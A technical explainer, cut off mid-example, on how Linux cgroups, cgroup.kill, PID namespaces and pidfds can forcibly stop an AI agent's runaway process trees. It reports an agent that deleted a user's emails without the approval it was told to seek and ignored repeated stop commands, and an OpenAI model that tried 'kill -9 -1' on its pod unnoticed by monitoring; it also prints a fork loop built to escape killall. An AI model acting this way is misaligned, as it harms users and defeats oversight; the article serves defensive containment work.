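# Short-lived process trees and kernel-enforced kill switches for AI agents

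## What is an agent's process tree, and why would the kernel end it?

An AI agent is a language model coupled to software that lets it read files, run commands, and call other services. When an agent runs a command, the operating system starts an ordinary program, which may start others. Most of these programs finish within seconds, but some loop, multiply, use up the machine's memory, or keep running after the agent has moved on. A kernel-enforced kill switch lets the operating system end all of them together once they pass a limit or a deadline, whether or not the programs or the agent cooperate. These kill switches usually run on Linux, as do most published agent sandboxes (closed-off environments for unvetted code). The mechanisms predate AI agents and also underlie the containers in which companies run web services.

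### Processes, signals and trees

A process is a running program with its own memory and an identifying number called the process ID (PID). The kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, creates every process, gives it processor time and memory, and ends it. Programs make requests to the kernel through system calls, two of which start nearly every new program on a Linux machine.

The `fork` call duplicates the process that makes it. According to the Linux man-pages' *fork(2)*, the copy (the child) gets its own PID and separate memory, while the original (the parent) keeps running. The `exec` call replaces the program inside a process but keeps the same process and PID. Programmers often describe this as starting a new process, a description the Linux man-pages' *execve(2)* calls "highly misleading".

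Suppose someone types `pytest`, the name of a common tool for testing Python code, into a shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The shell forks, and the copy execs pytest. With the right plug-in pytest starts several workers, and one of the tests may need a small web server, which its worker starts. The result is a process tree, meaning a process together with everything it has started, directly or through its children:

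```
shell
└── pytest
    ├── worker 1
    │   └── test web server
    ├── worker 2
    └── worker 3
```

Growing such a tree takes very little time or memory. Linux lets parent and child share memory until one of them writes to it, so a fork requires only some bookkeeping. A faulty program can therefore make many copies of itself very quickly.

In this scheme, a child process can outlive its parent. If worker 1 crashes, the web server becomes an orphan but keeps running. The kernel gives it a new parent, normally the process with PID 1 (Linux man-pages, *pid_namespaces(7)*).

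To end another process, a process has the kernel send it a signal, which is a short numbered notice. SIGTERM is the ordinary request to terminate, and a program can block or ignore it, or catch it and run clean-up code. According to the Linux man-pages' *signal(7)*, the only signals that a process cannot catch, block or ignore are SIGKILL, which ends the process, and SIGSTOP, which pauses it.

A child process inherits its parent's signal settings, and an "ignore" setting survives `exec`, so one line of code at the top of a tree can make every process below it ignore SIGTERM unless some program changes the setting back. But a child does not inherit its parent's alarms, so a ten-minute alarm in the parent puts no time limit on its children.

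### One step of an agent

The harness is the program that passes the model's requests to tools and returns the results. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) describes how the harness of Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, works internally.

The harness runs on the user's computer. It assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it over HTTP to the model, which usually runs on a remote server. The model replies with either a final message for the user or a tool call, which requests one action. A call to the shell tool names a command and can also specify a working directory and a timeout in milliseconds. The harness then starts a local process for the command, and that process may start others. When the command finishes, the harness appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating the cycle until the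 model produces a final message. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and each shell call can start its own process tree.

In Bolin's account, the model can include a timeout with each command or omit it, so a deadline that has to hold for every call must be set outside the model's request. Bolin also notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the harness's own shell tool. Tools that the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside services, have to supply their own guardrails.

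### What a single kill ends

The effect of a kill depends on whether the harness runs inside or outside the sandbox. Anthropic has run its hosted agents both ways. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, it first put the harness, the session log and the environment in which its model Claude ran code into one container. One advantage was that the harness could edit files directly. But when a container failed, the session was lost. Engineers also had trouble telling what had failed, because a bug in the harness, a lost network packet and a dead container all looked the same from outside.

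Anthropic then moved the harness out of the container and the session log out of the harness. If a container dies, Claude now gets an ordinary tool-call error, and if Claude retries, the harness can have a new container set up. If the harness crashes, a new one can read the log and resume from the last event.

The second layout is clearly more reliable, but it is a narrower kill switch. Killing the container ends the runaway command but not the loop that issued it, which may issue the same command again a moment later. To stop the agent, an operator must also kill the harness and keep anything from restarting it. Some kills end neither the loop nor the work causing the problem. If the problem is in a plugged-in MCP server, for example, ending the shell tool's processes does not affect it. Anthropic describes a worse case from its old layout, in which an attacker who obtained the credentials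 stored beside the agent's code could start new sessions elsewhere, and no kill inside the original container would stop them.

In most systems, an agent has no process of its own. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) cites OpenHands and SWE-agent, two coding agents that run their tools in a container and their reasoning loop in a controller outside it. When such a system has several agents, they are typically threads or coroutines within the one controller. SIGKILL ends a process with all its threads, so the kernel can't kill one of these agents without killing the rest. The Quine project removes the split between the agent and its processes.

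Ke instead makes every agent a native process under POSIX, the standard that Unix-like systems share. The agent's identity is its process ID (PID). It receives its task as a command-line argument and its data through standard input, and it reports success or failure through its exit status. It has four tools: `sh` runs a shell command, `fork` starts a child agent with its own task, `exec` restarts the agent with an empty conversation under the same PID, and `exit` ends it. The model still runs remotely and keeps nothing between calls. The local process holds the conversation, so killing that process ends that agent, though any files it wrote remain.

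In one exploratory run, Ke gave an agent only eight turns to search 1,000 files. The agent forked ten workers, some of which forked again, and the process tree grew to 36 sessions on three levels, each running its own reasoning loop.

Ke argues that the kernel contains such agents because it limits a faulty or hostile agent as it limits any program. The argument is sound as far as the mechanisms go, but the reported runs exercise delegation and the renewal of long conversations, and no agent in them was killed for reaching a limit. Running agents as processes also doesn't make a *tree* of them easy to stop. If someone had killed the top agent in the file search, the parent-child relation would not have ended the other 35. To be stopped together, they would have to belong to a common group that the kernel can kill as a unit.

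*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) describes treating an agent as a process as "workable but incomplete". An agent may persist for weeks, through restarts and moves between machines, and a process carries no record of the agent's goals or delegated permissions. This objection is fair for agents, but it is weaker for short-lived process trees that run single commands, because they have a clear start and should have a clear end.

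### A test suite that multiplies

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in an unfamiliar code repository. It asks to run the repository's test suite, and the harness runs it with limits of 2 GB of memory, 256 processes and 10 minutes. Because of a separate fault in the suite, its processes keep starting copies of themselves, and each copy leaks memory.

UT Austin's course slides *OS isolation* set nearly the same limits (1 GiB, 128 processes, 10 minutes) for grading students' programs, and extend the same threat model to an agent that runs a stranger's build or tests. Most such code is merely buggy, but the slides recommend designing for hostile programs, which might start a fork loop to starve other programs of resources or leave a background process running after grading ends.

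As an invented but plausible example of how the bounds interact, suppose each process starts one copy of itself every second and grows to 20 MB. The number of processes doubles every second, so after six seconds there are 64, using about 1.3 GB. A second later there would be 128, using about 2.6 GB, so the tree hits the memory bound first. If each process used only 5 MB, the count would reach 256 after eight seconds, with memory use at only 1.3 GB. Without any bounds, the count would in theory pass a million after twenty seconds. The ten-minute deadline would still be more than nine minutes away, which is why UT Austin's *Sandbox mechanics*, a companion set of slides, warns that a timeout alone prevents neither memory exhaustion nor a fork bomb (a program that only makes copies of itself).

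The bounds also differ in their effects. When the tree reaches the process limit, `fork` fails with an error, but the existing 256 processes keep running, so something else has to end the tree.

Designs for this situation combine a short life, enforced limits and a kill that the target cannot refuse.

A short-lived process tree is one that the harness starts for a single command or task and destroys afterwards, keeping anything of value elsewhere. This prevents leftovers from piling up over hundreds of tool calls, and killing the tree loses at most the work in progress.

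An enforced limit is one that a program cannot bypass. UT Austin contrasts enforced limits with cooperative arrangements like `$PATH`, the setting that tells a shell where to look for programs. Any program can bypass `$PATH` by using a full file path. On Linux, the main tool for enforcing limits is the cgroup.

- A **cgroup**, or control group, is a set of processes that the kernel counts, limits and can kill together. Every process belongs to exactly one and a child starts out in its parent's, as Heo (2015), in *Control Group v2*, the kernel's reference document, sets out.
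- A **PID namespace** is a private process table, with its own numbering that starts at 1. When its process number 1 ends, the kernel kills all the other members with SIGKILL.
- A **watchdog** is a timer or monitor that ends a process tree when a deadline passes or a sign of life is missing. Cgroups do not make it superfluous, because they meter what a group uses and take no account of the time on the clock, so a job that sleeps for an hour breaks no limit.

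If the harness puts the test suite's first process in its own cgroup, every descendant starts there too, and the limits of 2 GB and 256 processes apply to all of them combined. Processes in the tree can create smaller groups inside that cgroup if they have permission, but according to Heo, nothing in those groups can escape the restrictions set on the groups above them.

Writing a 1 to a cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file sends SIGKILL to every process in the cgroup, including orphans. Windows job objects are a rough counterpart, and Sharma and Shah propose using them to cap and terminate an agent's tools.

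The supervisor is the process that starts a tree and is responsible for ending it. In the design that UT Austin teaches, the supervisor kills the whole cgroup instead of just the shell, then collects a receipt recording how the job ended and what resources it used. The sample receipt shows a SIGKILL, one out-of-memory kill, 599 seconds of processor time and peak memory use of 1.0 GiB. If the harness passes this receipt to the model, the model may be able to tell failing tests from a job that hit its memory limit.

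### Why not just tell the agent to stop?

In the test suite example, even a fully cooperative model could not intervene while the processes double. In the loop that Bolin describes, the harness queries the model again only after it receives the command's output, so until then the model computes nothing for this agent.

A stop message can also fail after it reaches the model. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported that an agent built on the OpenClaw software was deleting emails from her inbox although she had told it to seek approval first. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports that the agent ignored repeated commands to stop, sent from her phone. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), she had to terminate it from the Mac mini it was running on. Yue's explanation was that her instruction to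 seek approval had been lost in compaction, when a harness replaces a long conversation with a shorter version to save space. This explanation rests on her own account, so it may be wrong in detail. Even so, an instruction in the conversation works only while it stays there and the model follows it.

Compacting an agent's conversation cannot remove a memory limit on its cgroup, because the kernel enforces that limit outside the conversation. Even a Quine agent that wipes its conversation through `exec` keeps its PID and stays in its cgroup. Sharma and Shah generalize this into a rule that systems should treat a model's output as a proposal and let deterministic machinery control what takes effect.

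SIGTERM has the same weakness as the message from the phone, because a program can ignore it. It is still worth sending, since a program that catches it can finish writing a file or delete its temporary data, which SIGKILL does not allow. A supervisor can send SIGTERM, wait a few seconds and then send SIGKILL to any remaining processes, as long as sending SIGKILL does not depend on a response to SIGTERM.

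## How does the kernel find and kill every process in the tree?

When the test suite reaches its ten-minute deadline, the supervisor reliably knows only one PID, that of the process it started. Dozens of other processes that it didn't start may be running by then. To kill them all, it needs a property that they share and cannot change. Unix systems offer several candidates, but an ordinary program can change some of them without special privileges.

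### Listing the processes and signalling each one

Reading the system's list of running processes and sending SIGKILL to each one in the tree can miss some, because a process can fork after the list is read but before the signal reaches it. The new child isn't on the list, so it gets no signal. `killall`, a standard command that kills programs by name, works from a list in the same way.

Xen Project's *Killing Processes that Don't Want to be Killed*, an article from the developers of a system for running virtual machines, shows how little code it takes to exploit the gap:

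```c
while (1) {
    if (fork())
        _exit(0);
}
```

`fork` returns in both processes, with a nonzero value in the parent and zero in the child. The parent therefore exits at once, and the child repeats the loop. The program's PID keeps changing, but only one or two processes exist at any moment, so it would never reach the test suite's limits of 256 processes and 2 GB. On the article's virtual machine, it caused a load of about 50%, but no process visibly accounted for the load and everything else stayed responsive. `killall` frequently found nothing to kill, and when it did hit a process, that process had often already forked.

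Running `killall` a thousand times would very likely work against a program that wins the race only by chance, but the Xen Project warns that an attacker may have found a way to win it every time. It is also hard to tell when every process is dead, because a process list may miss one that is still running.

PID reuse can also cause a supervisor to kill the wrong program. According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel gives each new process the lowest free number above the last one it handed out, and starts again from the bottom when it reaches the maximum. If a listed process exits and the kernel gives its PID to an unrelated program before the supervisor sends its signal, the signal kills that program instead, provided the supervisor has permission to kill it. On a quiet machine a number takes a long time to come around again, but with a maximum of 32,768, a traditional default, a loop that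 creates 5,000 processes a second uses up every number in under seven seconds. Heo warns that even `cgroup.procs`, the kernel's own list of a cgroup's members, can show a PID twice because the kernel recycled it during the read.

A supervisor can avoid signaling the wrong process by using a pidfd, a file descriptor (the kind of handle a program normally holds on an open file) that refers to one particular process. A signal sent through a pidfd either reaches that process or fails with an error because the process is gone. The supervisor can also wait on the pidfd to learn when the process exits. It is safest to get the pidfd when the process is created, because one opened later from a PID may already refer to the wrong process. CS50's *clone, __clone2, clone3*, a copy of the Linux manual hosted by a Harvard course, documents that `clone3`, a more flexible relative of `fork`, has a field for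 returning a pidfd.

The kernel does not reuse a dead child's PID until its parent has collected the exit status, so a supervisor can kill its direct children by PID fairly safely, even without pidfds. The risk of killing the wrong process is with grandchildren and orphans, which the supervisor must find before it can get pidfds for them. A pidfd ensures that a kill signal goes to the intended process, but it doesn't help the supervisor find the rest of the tree.

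### Killing everything within reach

If a process calls `kill` with -1 in place of a PID, the kernel signals every process that the caller has permission to signal, so the caller doesn't need a list of PIDs. The kernel keeps the system's process list locked for the whole operation, which prevents the forking loop from adding a new child that the signal would miss. The Xen Project uses this mode to kill an untrusted program and its children. It runs the program under a user ID that nothing else uses, then has a separate process, the reaper, switch to that ID and call `kill(-1, 9)`, where 9 is the number of SIGKILL.

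In its simple form this is still a race, because the reaper and the untrusted program share a user ID and whichever makes the call first kills the other. The reaper can avoid the race because each process has three user IDs, called real, effective and saved. To send a signal, an unprivileged process needs its real or effective ID to match the target's real or saved ID. The reaper therefore takes the untrusted program's ID as its effective ID only, and keeps a private ID as its real and saved IDs. It can then kill the untrusted program, which has no permission to kill it. No other processes can share the private ID, because the reaper's call would kill them too.

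This works because the user ID separates the tree from other processes. Without that separation, `kill(-1)` can also kill processes outside the tree. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that had many stuck `find` processes (file searches) and found that every shell command hung. It then tried to run `kill -9 -1`, which would have sent SIGKILL to every process it was allowed to kill on its pod, a set of containers that run together on one machine. The command timed out and did not execute. OpenAI had been replaying a small set of earlier internal tasks under new monitoring, and it lists this case among the actions that the monitoring missed and that it judged to be low-severity.

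Schmalbach, a software developer, points out in the commentary *An OpenAI Model Tried `kill -9 -1` When Its Shell Hung* that the model's permissions determined which processes the command targeted, regardless of which were stuck. Linux spares process 1 and the caller, but the command targeted every other process the model could signal, including any with unsaved data. Schmalbach recommends giving each run its own user ID and the narrowest practical PID namespace. The agent would then ask for a restart, and a supervisor would restart only that agent's job.

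OpenAI does not report how often models issue such commands, but the case shows that a model may try to clean up its own process tree using whatever access it has. It is unclear whether the command would have fixed the problem, because a process stuck inside the kernel can stay there even after a SIGKILL.

### Links that a process can drop

Most harnesses don't reserve a user ID for each command. A common approach is to put the command in a process group, a set of processes that a shell uses to manage a job, and to kill the group with one call. The call reliably kills the processes in the group at that moment, but any unprivileged process can leave the group by calling `setpgid`. The Xen Project's article adds this call to its loop so that each child immediately moves to a new group, which makes killing the group as unreliable as killing by PID.

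A session holds one or more process groups, usually everything started from one terminal. A process can leave its session by calling `setsid`, which also requires no privilege. Linux has no call that kills a whole session.

Programs drop these links for innocent reasons too. A server that should keep running after its user logs out traditionally turns itself into a daemon, a background process detached from whatever started it:

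1. The program forks and the parent exits, so the shell regards the command as finished.
2. The child calls `setsid`, which puts it in a new session and a new process group.
3. The child forks again and exits. The surviving grandchild does not lead its session, so it can't accidentally acquire a terminal.

Suppose an agent's test script starts a database this way. The shell command returns in a second and the harness reports success, but the database keeps running, with a different parent, process group and session from the shell's. A later tool call may fail because the database still holds its network port.

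The orphaned database normally becomes a child of PID 1, but according to the Linux man-pages, a nearer ancestor can become its parent instead by declaring itself a "subreaper". A supervisor that does this becomes the parent of the tree's orphans and can collect their exit statuses. To kill them, the supervisor still has to list its children and signal each one, and a program that keeps forking can again create processes faster than the supervisor kills them.

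Turning into a daemon changes neither a process's cgroup nor its PID namespace, which is why sandboxes rely on these two.

| What defines the tree | Can a process leave? | Does a kill reach every descendant? | Privilege and setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent links | Yes, when its parent exits | No, the supervisor must search for them | None |
| Process group | Yes, with `setpgid` or `setsid` | No, only those still in the group | No privilege; one call at the start |
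| Session | Yes, with `setsid` | No, and no single call kills a session | No privilege; one call at the start |
| User ID | Not without privilege | Yes, if they all keep the ID | Privilege to switch user IDs; a reserved ID for each tree |
| Cgroup | Only with write access to a group above its own | Yes, including those in nested groups | Write access to part of the cgroup hierarchy; Linux 5.14 for `cgroup.kill` |
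| PID namespace | No | Yes, including those in nested namespaces | Administrator privilege, or permission to create a user namespace; a suitable first process |

Whether a process can leave its cgroup depends on which user it runs as. To move a process between groups, an unprivileged user needs write access to the `cgroup.procs` file of both the destination and the closest group that contains the source and destination. A supervisor can therefore let a sandboxed user move processes within one part of the hierarchy but not out of it. These file permissions don't stop a process that runs as root and can write to the whole cgroup file system. A container that runs commands as root needs a cgroup namespace, with the cgroup file system mounted using the `nsdelegate` option, or must make those files inaccessible to the commands.

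### Starting the tree inside its cgroup

A cgroup only helps if the whole tree is in it. Cgroups appear as directories in a special file system, so a supervisor creates one with `mkdir`. It can then start a command normally and move the new process into the group by writing its PID to `cgroup.procs`.

If the command forks before the supervisor moves it to the new group, the child and its descendants stay in the old group, because moving a process does not move its existing descendants. The new group's limits don't apply to them, and killing the new group doesn't kill them. The delay before the move is very short with an ordinary shell command, but a hostile program could fork immediately. The new group's memory count can also be wrong, because memory the process used before the move stays charged to the old group.

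Since version 5.7, Linux can create a process directly in a cgroup. The supervisor opens the group's directory and passes its file descriptor to `clone3` with the flag `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP`. The child is in the group before it executes its first instruction, so it has no time to fork outside the group. The same call can return a pidfd, so the supervisor has an exact handle on the first process as well as a group that holds all the others.

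A harness whose programming language gives no access to `clone3` can get nearly the same result with a small launcher that moves itself into the group before using `exec` to become the untrusted command. The launcher is trusted code and forks nothing, so it leaves no child process outside the group.

Direct creation also avoids the overhead of moving a process, which Heo describes as relatively high. Moving takes a lock that forks elsewhere on the machine also need, and Tao (2025), in *[PATCH v4 1/3] cgroup*, reports noticeable contention with `fork`, `exec` and process exit on large machines that create and delete containers often. An agent that gets a new group for each of several hundred tool calls would produce this kind of load. The usual sequence of creating a group, enabling its controls and starting the first process with `CLONE_INTO_CGROUP` avoids that lock.

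### What `cgroup.kill` does

For years, supervisors killed a cgroup by reading its list of members, signalling each one, and repeating until the list was empty. Systemd, which manages services on most Linux systems, did this recursively. A more careful supervisor could first freeze the group, which pauses every process in it. Frozen processes can't fork, but they still die on SIGKILL.

In April 2021, Brauner (2021), in *[RFC PATCH] cgroup*, proposed a file named `cgroup.signal` for sending signals to a whole group, though at first it would support only SIGKILL. Six days later he replaced it with a narrower design, `cgroup.kill`. This was added in Linux 5.14 and, according to the Linux kernel's *Merge branch 'for-5.14'*, will hopefully replace the various programs that "keep killing till empty".

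Brauner (2021), in *[PATCH 1/5] cgroup*, sets out the code. When a supervisor writes a 1 to the file, the kernel does the following:

1. It takes a lock that stops processes from moving between cgroups during the kill.
2. It marks the group with a flag, `CGRP_KILL`.
3. It walks through the group's processes and sends SIGKILL to each, skipping any that already have a fatal signal waiting.
4. It clears the flag.
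5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for every group below this one, and then releases the lock.

The lock does not stop ordinary forks, so children can appear during the walk. The kernel's fork code handles them with two checks. If the parent already has a SIGKILL pending, the kernel abandons the fork. Otherwise, the kernel adds the child to the group and then checks the flag. If the flag is set, the kernel sends the child a SIGKILL, and the child dies before it runs any of its own code. The forking loop that defeats `killall` should therefore not be able to escape this kill.

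The kill includes nested cgroups, so a program can't protect its children by placing them in one. A container started inside the tree also dies, even if it has its own PID namespace, as long as it is still in the group or one below it. A harness that starts a command in the same cgroup as itself and then kills that group also kills itself, so the supervisor has to run outside the groups it kills. The machine's top-level cgroup has no `cgroup.kill` file.

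`cgroup.kill` does not kill kernel threads, which run the kernel's own code. A cgroup that contained one would never become empty, but Brauner expects kernel threads to be only in the top-level cgroup.

The kernel also does not allow a supervisor to kill a threaded cgroup, which lets an administrator spread the threads of one process over several groups. SIGKILL ends a process with all its threads, so killing one such group would also end threads in other groups. The write fails with `EOPNOTSUPP`, and the supervisor has to kill the ordinary group above it instead.

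The write returns once the kernel has sent the signals, which may be before the processes are dead. To find out when they are gone, the supervisor watches the file `cgroup.events`. Its `populated` field changes from 1 to 0 when no live process remains in the group or any group below it, and the kernel notifies programs waiting for the change. The group stays open after the kill, so if a process outside it starts a new command in it, that command runs normally.

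Unlike permission to send signals, permission to write to `cgroup.kill` lets the holder kill every process in the group, whoever owns it. Anyone who receives an open file descriptor for the file can do the same. In April 2026, Xie, in *[PATCH] Documentation/cgroup-v2*, proposed adding a warning about this to the manual. Heo, who maintains the cgroup code, rejected the patch. The manual already advises administrators not to hand over a group's resource control files, and he compared the complaint to giving a shell root privileges and then noticing that it yields a root shell. He is right that the behaviour is intended, but Xie's proposed warning still contains a practical rule for sandbox authors, which is to keep the file on the supervisor's side.

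### The child that could escape

In January 2025 Heo (2025), in *Maybe a race window in cgroup.kill?*, asked Brauner about a sequence of events that the two checks in the fork code did not cover. He had noticed it while reading the code. The trouble arises when the whole kill fits into a short interval near the end of a fork:

| The kernel's work on the fork | The kernel's work on the kill |
|---|---|
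| Checks the parent for a waiting SIGKILL and finds none | |
| Commits to creating the child | |
| | Sets the flag |
| | Sends SIGKILL to every process in the group; the child is not on the list yet |
| | Clears the flag |
| Adds the child to the group and checks the flag, which is down | |

In the first version of the code, a child could survive the kill that ended its parent. The code assumed that the flag would still be set when a late child reached the second check, but nothing guaranteed that. Once the kernel had cleared the flag, the fork code could not detect that a kill had happened.

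In 2021, Brauner had considered a stricter design in which the kernel would take a heavier lock that forces all ongoing forks to finish before the killing starts. He judged it unnecessary because he thought the existing checks were robust enough to stop fork bombs. Butt, in *[PATCH] cgroup*, confirmed the race and also decided against the lock, but because supervisors usually use `cgroup.kill` in an emergency such as a memory shortage, and waiting for the lock would add another point where the kill could stall.

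Butt replaced the flag with a counter for each group. Every kill raises the counter by one, and unlike the flag, the counter keeps its new value after the kill ends. The fork code saves the counter's value early on and compares it with the current value after adding the child to the group. If the value has changed, a kill began in between, and the kernel sends the child a SIGKILL.

The fix went into Linux 6.14. The kernel's merge note, *Merge tag 'cgroup-for-6.14-rc2-fixes'*, states that a newly forked task could escape `cgroup.kill`. Butt also marked the fix for maintained older versions back to 5.14, where `cgroup.kill` first appeared, so whether a machine has it depends on its updates as much as on its version number.

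The window for this race is narrow, and an ordinary test suite would almost never hit it. The discussion began with a reading of the code rather than an observed failure. But a program that does nothing but fork is in or near the window much of the time, and stopping such programs is the main reason for wanting `cgroup.kill`. An escaped child stays in its cgroup, so the group's limits still apply to it and `populated` stays at 1. A supervisor that waits for `populated` to reach 0, and writes to `cgroup.kill` again if it doesn't, will kill the child on a later attempt unless the race repeats. This precaution takes almost no extra work and is sensible on a patched kernel too.

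The kernel's own tests were very unlikely to detect the problem. Brauner (2021), in *[PATCH v3 1/5] cgroup*, includes three. One starts 100 processes in a single group and kills it. Another spreads five processes across a hierarchy of ten groups and kills the top group. The third, a fork-bomb test, calls `fork` only twice, which makes four processes that then sleep in a loop. The test waits a tenth of a second, kills the group, and checks that its process count is zero and that `populated` reads 0.

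The forking is normally over by the time of the kill. The test confirms that the kill reaches children and grandchildren that the test program did not start directly, but it does not stress the code that handles forks during a kill. Running the Xen Project's loop many times would test that code better.

### Killing a PID namespace through its first process

If a tree runs in its own PID namespace, a supervisor can also end it by killing the namespace's process 1, a method that predates `cgroup.kill` by many years. In *pid namespaces*, the change that made the other members die with process 1, Bhattiprolu describes how the kernel walks through the namespace's table of PIDs and sends SIGKILL to every process in it. The table includes processes in nested namespaces, because they also have a PID in each namespace above their own.

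After process 1 ends, the kernel creates no more processes in the namespace, and `fork` fails with the error `ENOMEM`. This makes the kill more final than a write to `cgroup.kill`, which leaves the group usable.

A process can't avoid being killed by leaving its PID namespace, because the kernel fixes that namespace when the process is created. The `unshare` and `setns` calls affect only children that the process creates afterwards, and they can place those children only in the same namespace or one nested below it.

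Other processes in the namespace, even privileged ones, can send process 1 only signals that it has a handler for, so a runaway command inside the sandbox can't bring down the namespace by sending process 1 a SIGKILL. From a namespace further up, SIGKILL always works, but SIGTERM works only if process 1 has a handler for it. If a harness runs a simple program as process 1 and sends it SIGTERM before SIGKILL, the SIGTERM may have no effect, and the harness then waits out the grace period unnecessarily.

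For short-lived trees, the most useful property may be that the kernel kills leftover processes without a supervisor having to decide to. If the harness makes each command process 1 of a new namespace, anything the command leaves running in the background dies when the command finishes. The daemonised database from the earlier example would die with the test script that started it.

Process 1 also adopts the namespace's orphaned processes and has to collect their exit statuses when they die. Ordinary programs aren't written to do this, so dead entries can pile up in the process table when one runs as process 1. Sandboxes often make process 1 a tiny program that starts the real command, collects the orphans' exit statuses and exits when the command does.

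Creating a PID namespace normally requires administrator privilege. An unprivileged program can often create a user namespace first and gain the necessary privilege inside it, but some Linux distributions restrict unprivileged programs from creating user namespaces.

Brauner also explained in his 2021 patch why the kernel needs both mechanisms. If a container has its own cgroup and its own PID namespace, killing process 1 from outside is usually enough. But some containers share a PID namespace with the host or with each other, and some have helper processes outside the namespace that should die at the same time. A cgroup can hold all the processes in either case.

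A sandbox for agent commands is therefore better off using both a cgroup and a PID namespace. The cgroup sets the limits and defines which processes belong to the tree. The namespace kills any leftover processes when a command ends normally. It also covers the race on unpatched kernels, because a child that escaped `cgroup.kill` would still die with process 1.

Combining them has also caused trouble. After a kill, the supervisor removes the cgroup's directory. A killed process disappears from `cgroup.procs` slightly before it finishes its last work inside the kernel, and Linux 7.0 made the removal wait for that work to end. In May 2026, Heo, in *[PATCH] cgroup*, described how this could hang a machine. If the process removing the directory, such as systemd, also has to collect the dead members of a PID namespace, it can get stuck. The removal waits for the dead processes to go away, but they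 can't go away until that process collects them, which it can't do while it waits for the removal to finish. A harness that adopts its tools' orphans and removes their cgroups itself could hang in the same way.

The fix lets the removal return as soon as `cgroup.procs` is empty, and the kernel finishes the remaining work in the background. Torvalds merged the fix while Linux 7.1 was still in testing (*Merge tag 'cgroup-for-7.1-rc2-fixes'*).

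Windows combines several of these functions in the job object. Children of a process in a job normally join the same job and can break away only if the job's settings allow it. A single call to `TerminateJobObject` ends every process in the job. A supervisor can also configure the job so that Windows kills every process in it when the last open handle to the job closes, including when the supervisor crashes.

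## Which resources can be limited, and what happens at each limit?

A write to `cgroup.kill` ends every process in a group, but some program has to make that write. The kernel enforces resource limits automatically, but of the six cgroup limits below, only `memory.max` can lead it to kill anything. The six cover most of what a runaway command can use up. At the other five, the kernel slows the processes down or refuses a request, and the processes keep running until something else ends them.

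| File | What the kernel counts | What the kernel does at the limit | Where a supervisor can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `memory.high` | Memory the group uses | Slows the processes and reclaims memory | `high` in `memory.events` |
| `memory.max` | Memory the group uses | Reclaims memory, then kills if that frees too little | `max`, `oom` and `oom_kill` in `memory.events` |
| `memory.swap.max` | Memory moved out to disk | Refuses to move more | `max` in `memory.swap.events` |
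| `pids.max` | Processes and threads | Refuses to create more | `max` in `pids.events` |
| `cpu.max` | Processor time in each short period | Pauses the group until the next period | `nr_throttled` in `cpu.stat` |
| `io.max` | Bytes or operations per second on one disk | Delays reads and writes | Only running totals, in `io.stat` |

`memory.high` is a soft limit. If a group exceeds it, the kernel only slows the group down. The others are hard limits, which the kernel does not let a group exceed except briefly. Each file defaults to `max`, which means no limit.

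### Memory

According to Heo, the memory controller counts anonymous memory (a program's own data), the page cache (file contents that the kernel keeps in memory to speed up later reads), kernel data structures and network buffers. Because of the page cache, a high total doesn't always mean something is wrong. A test suite that reads 5 GB of files will fill a 2 GB allowance with cached pages, and the kernel will drop old pages to make room.

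When a group reaches `memory.max`, the kernel first tries to reclaim memory in this way, or by moving anonymous memory to swap (disk space used in place of memory). If it can't free enough, it starts the out-of-memory (OOM) killer inside the group. The program usually gets no warning. Linux counts most memory when a program first writes to it, so a program can successfully request 3 GB and then be killed partway through filling it.

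By default, an OOM kill ends one process at a time. If a supervisor writes a 1 to `memory.oom.group`, the kernel kills every process in that group and the groups below it together. This is nearly always the right setting for a tool call. Without it, a test suite that loses one worker may wait forever for that worker or report failures unrelated to the code.

Even with this setting, the kernel never OOM-kills a process whose `oom_score_adj` is -1000. Child processes inherit that value, so if an administrator has protected the harness this way, the launcher should reset the value before starting a command.

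`memory.swap.max` determines how soon a leaking program triggers the OOM killer. By default, a group with a 2 GB memory limit can also fill the machine's swap space, so the program could push gigabytes to disk, slowing everything else, before that happens. Setting `memory.swap.max` to 0 keeps the group's anonymous memory out of swap, so the leak leads to a kill at 2 GB.

`memory.high` is harder to use well. Above this limit, the kernel throttles the group and reclaims memory aggressively, but it never starts the OOM killer. Heo calls it the main mechanism for controlling memory because the slowdown gives a management program time to grant more memory or end the workload. This suits a long-running service monitored by such a program. Without one, setting `memory.high` just below `memory.max` can postpone the kill indefinitely, because a leaking program may slow down so much that it never reaches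 `memory.max`.

### Processes, processor time and disk traffic

`pids.max` counts threads as well as processes, so a test suite with eight workers of 16 threads each uses 128 places under a limit of 256. Once the group is full, `fork` and `clone` fail with the error `EAGAIN`. The limit only blocks the creation of new processes and threads, so a supervisor can still move processes into a full group or lower the limit below the current count, and the kernel won't kill the excess.

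`cpu.max` holds two numbers, a quota and a period, both in microseconds. The setting `200000 100000` allows 200 milliseconds of processor time in every 100 milliseconds, equivalent to two full cores. When the group has used its quota, its processes wait for the next period. An infinite loop can therefore run forever under `cpu.max`, at a limited speed. No cgroup file limits the total processor time a group may use, but `cpu.stat` records it, so a supervisor can read the total at intervals and kill the group once the total passes a threshold.

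`io.max` limits the rates of reads and writes separately on each disk, in bytes or operations per second. The kernel delays requests that exceed a limit, though it allows short bursts. Most programs write to the page cache, and the kernel copies the data to disk later. On ext2, ext4, Btrfs, F2FS and XFS, the kernel can attribute those later writes to the cgroup that caused them. On other file systems, it attributes them to the top-level cgroup, so the tool call's `io.max` doesn't limit them.

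### A configuration for the test suite

The running example limits one tool call to 2 GB of memory and 256 processes. An agent may run several tasks, and several calls at once, so the agent, the task and the call each need their own limits. The commands below, run as root, create these three levels. The figures for the agent and the task are illustrative, as are the processor and disk rates.

```sh
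cd /sys/fs/cgroup
mkdir -p agent/harness agent/task/call
for g in . agent agent/task; do
    echo "+cpu +io +memory +pids" > $g/cgroup.subtree_control
done

# everything the agent runs, including its harness
echo 6G   > agent/memory.max
echo 1024 > agent/pids.max

# one task
echo 4G   > agent/task/memory.max
echo 512  > agent/task/pids.max

# one tool call: the test suite
cd agent/task/call
echo 2G   > memory.max
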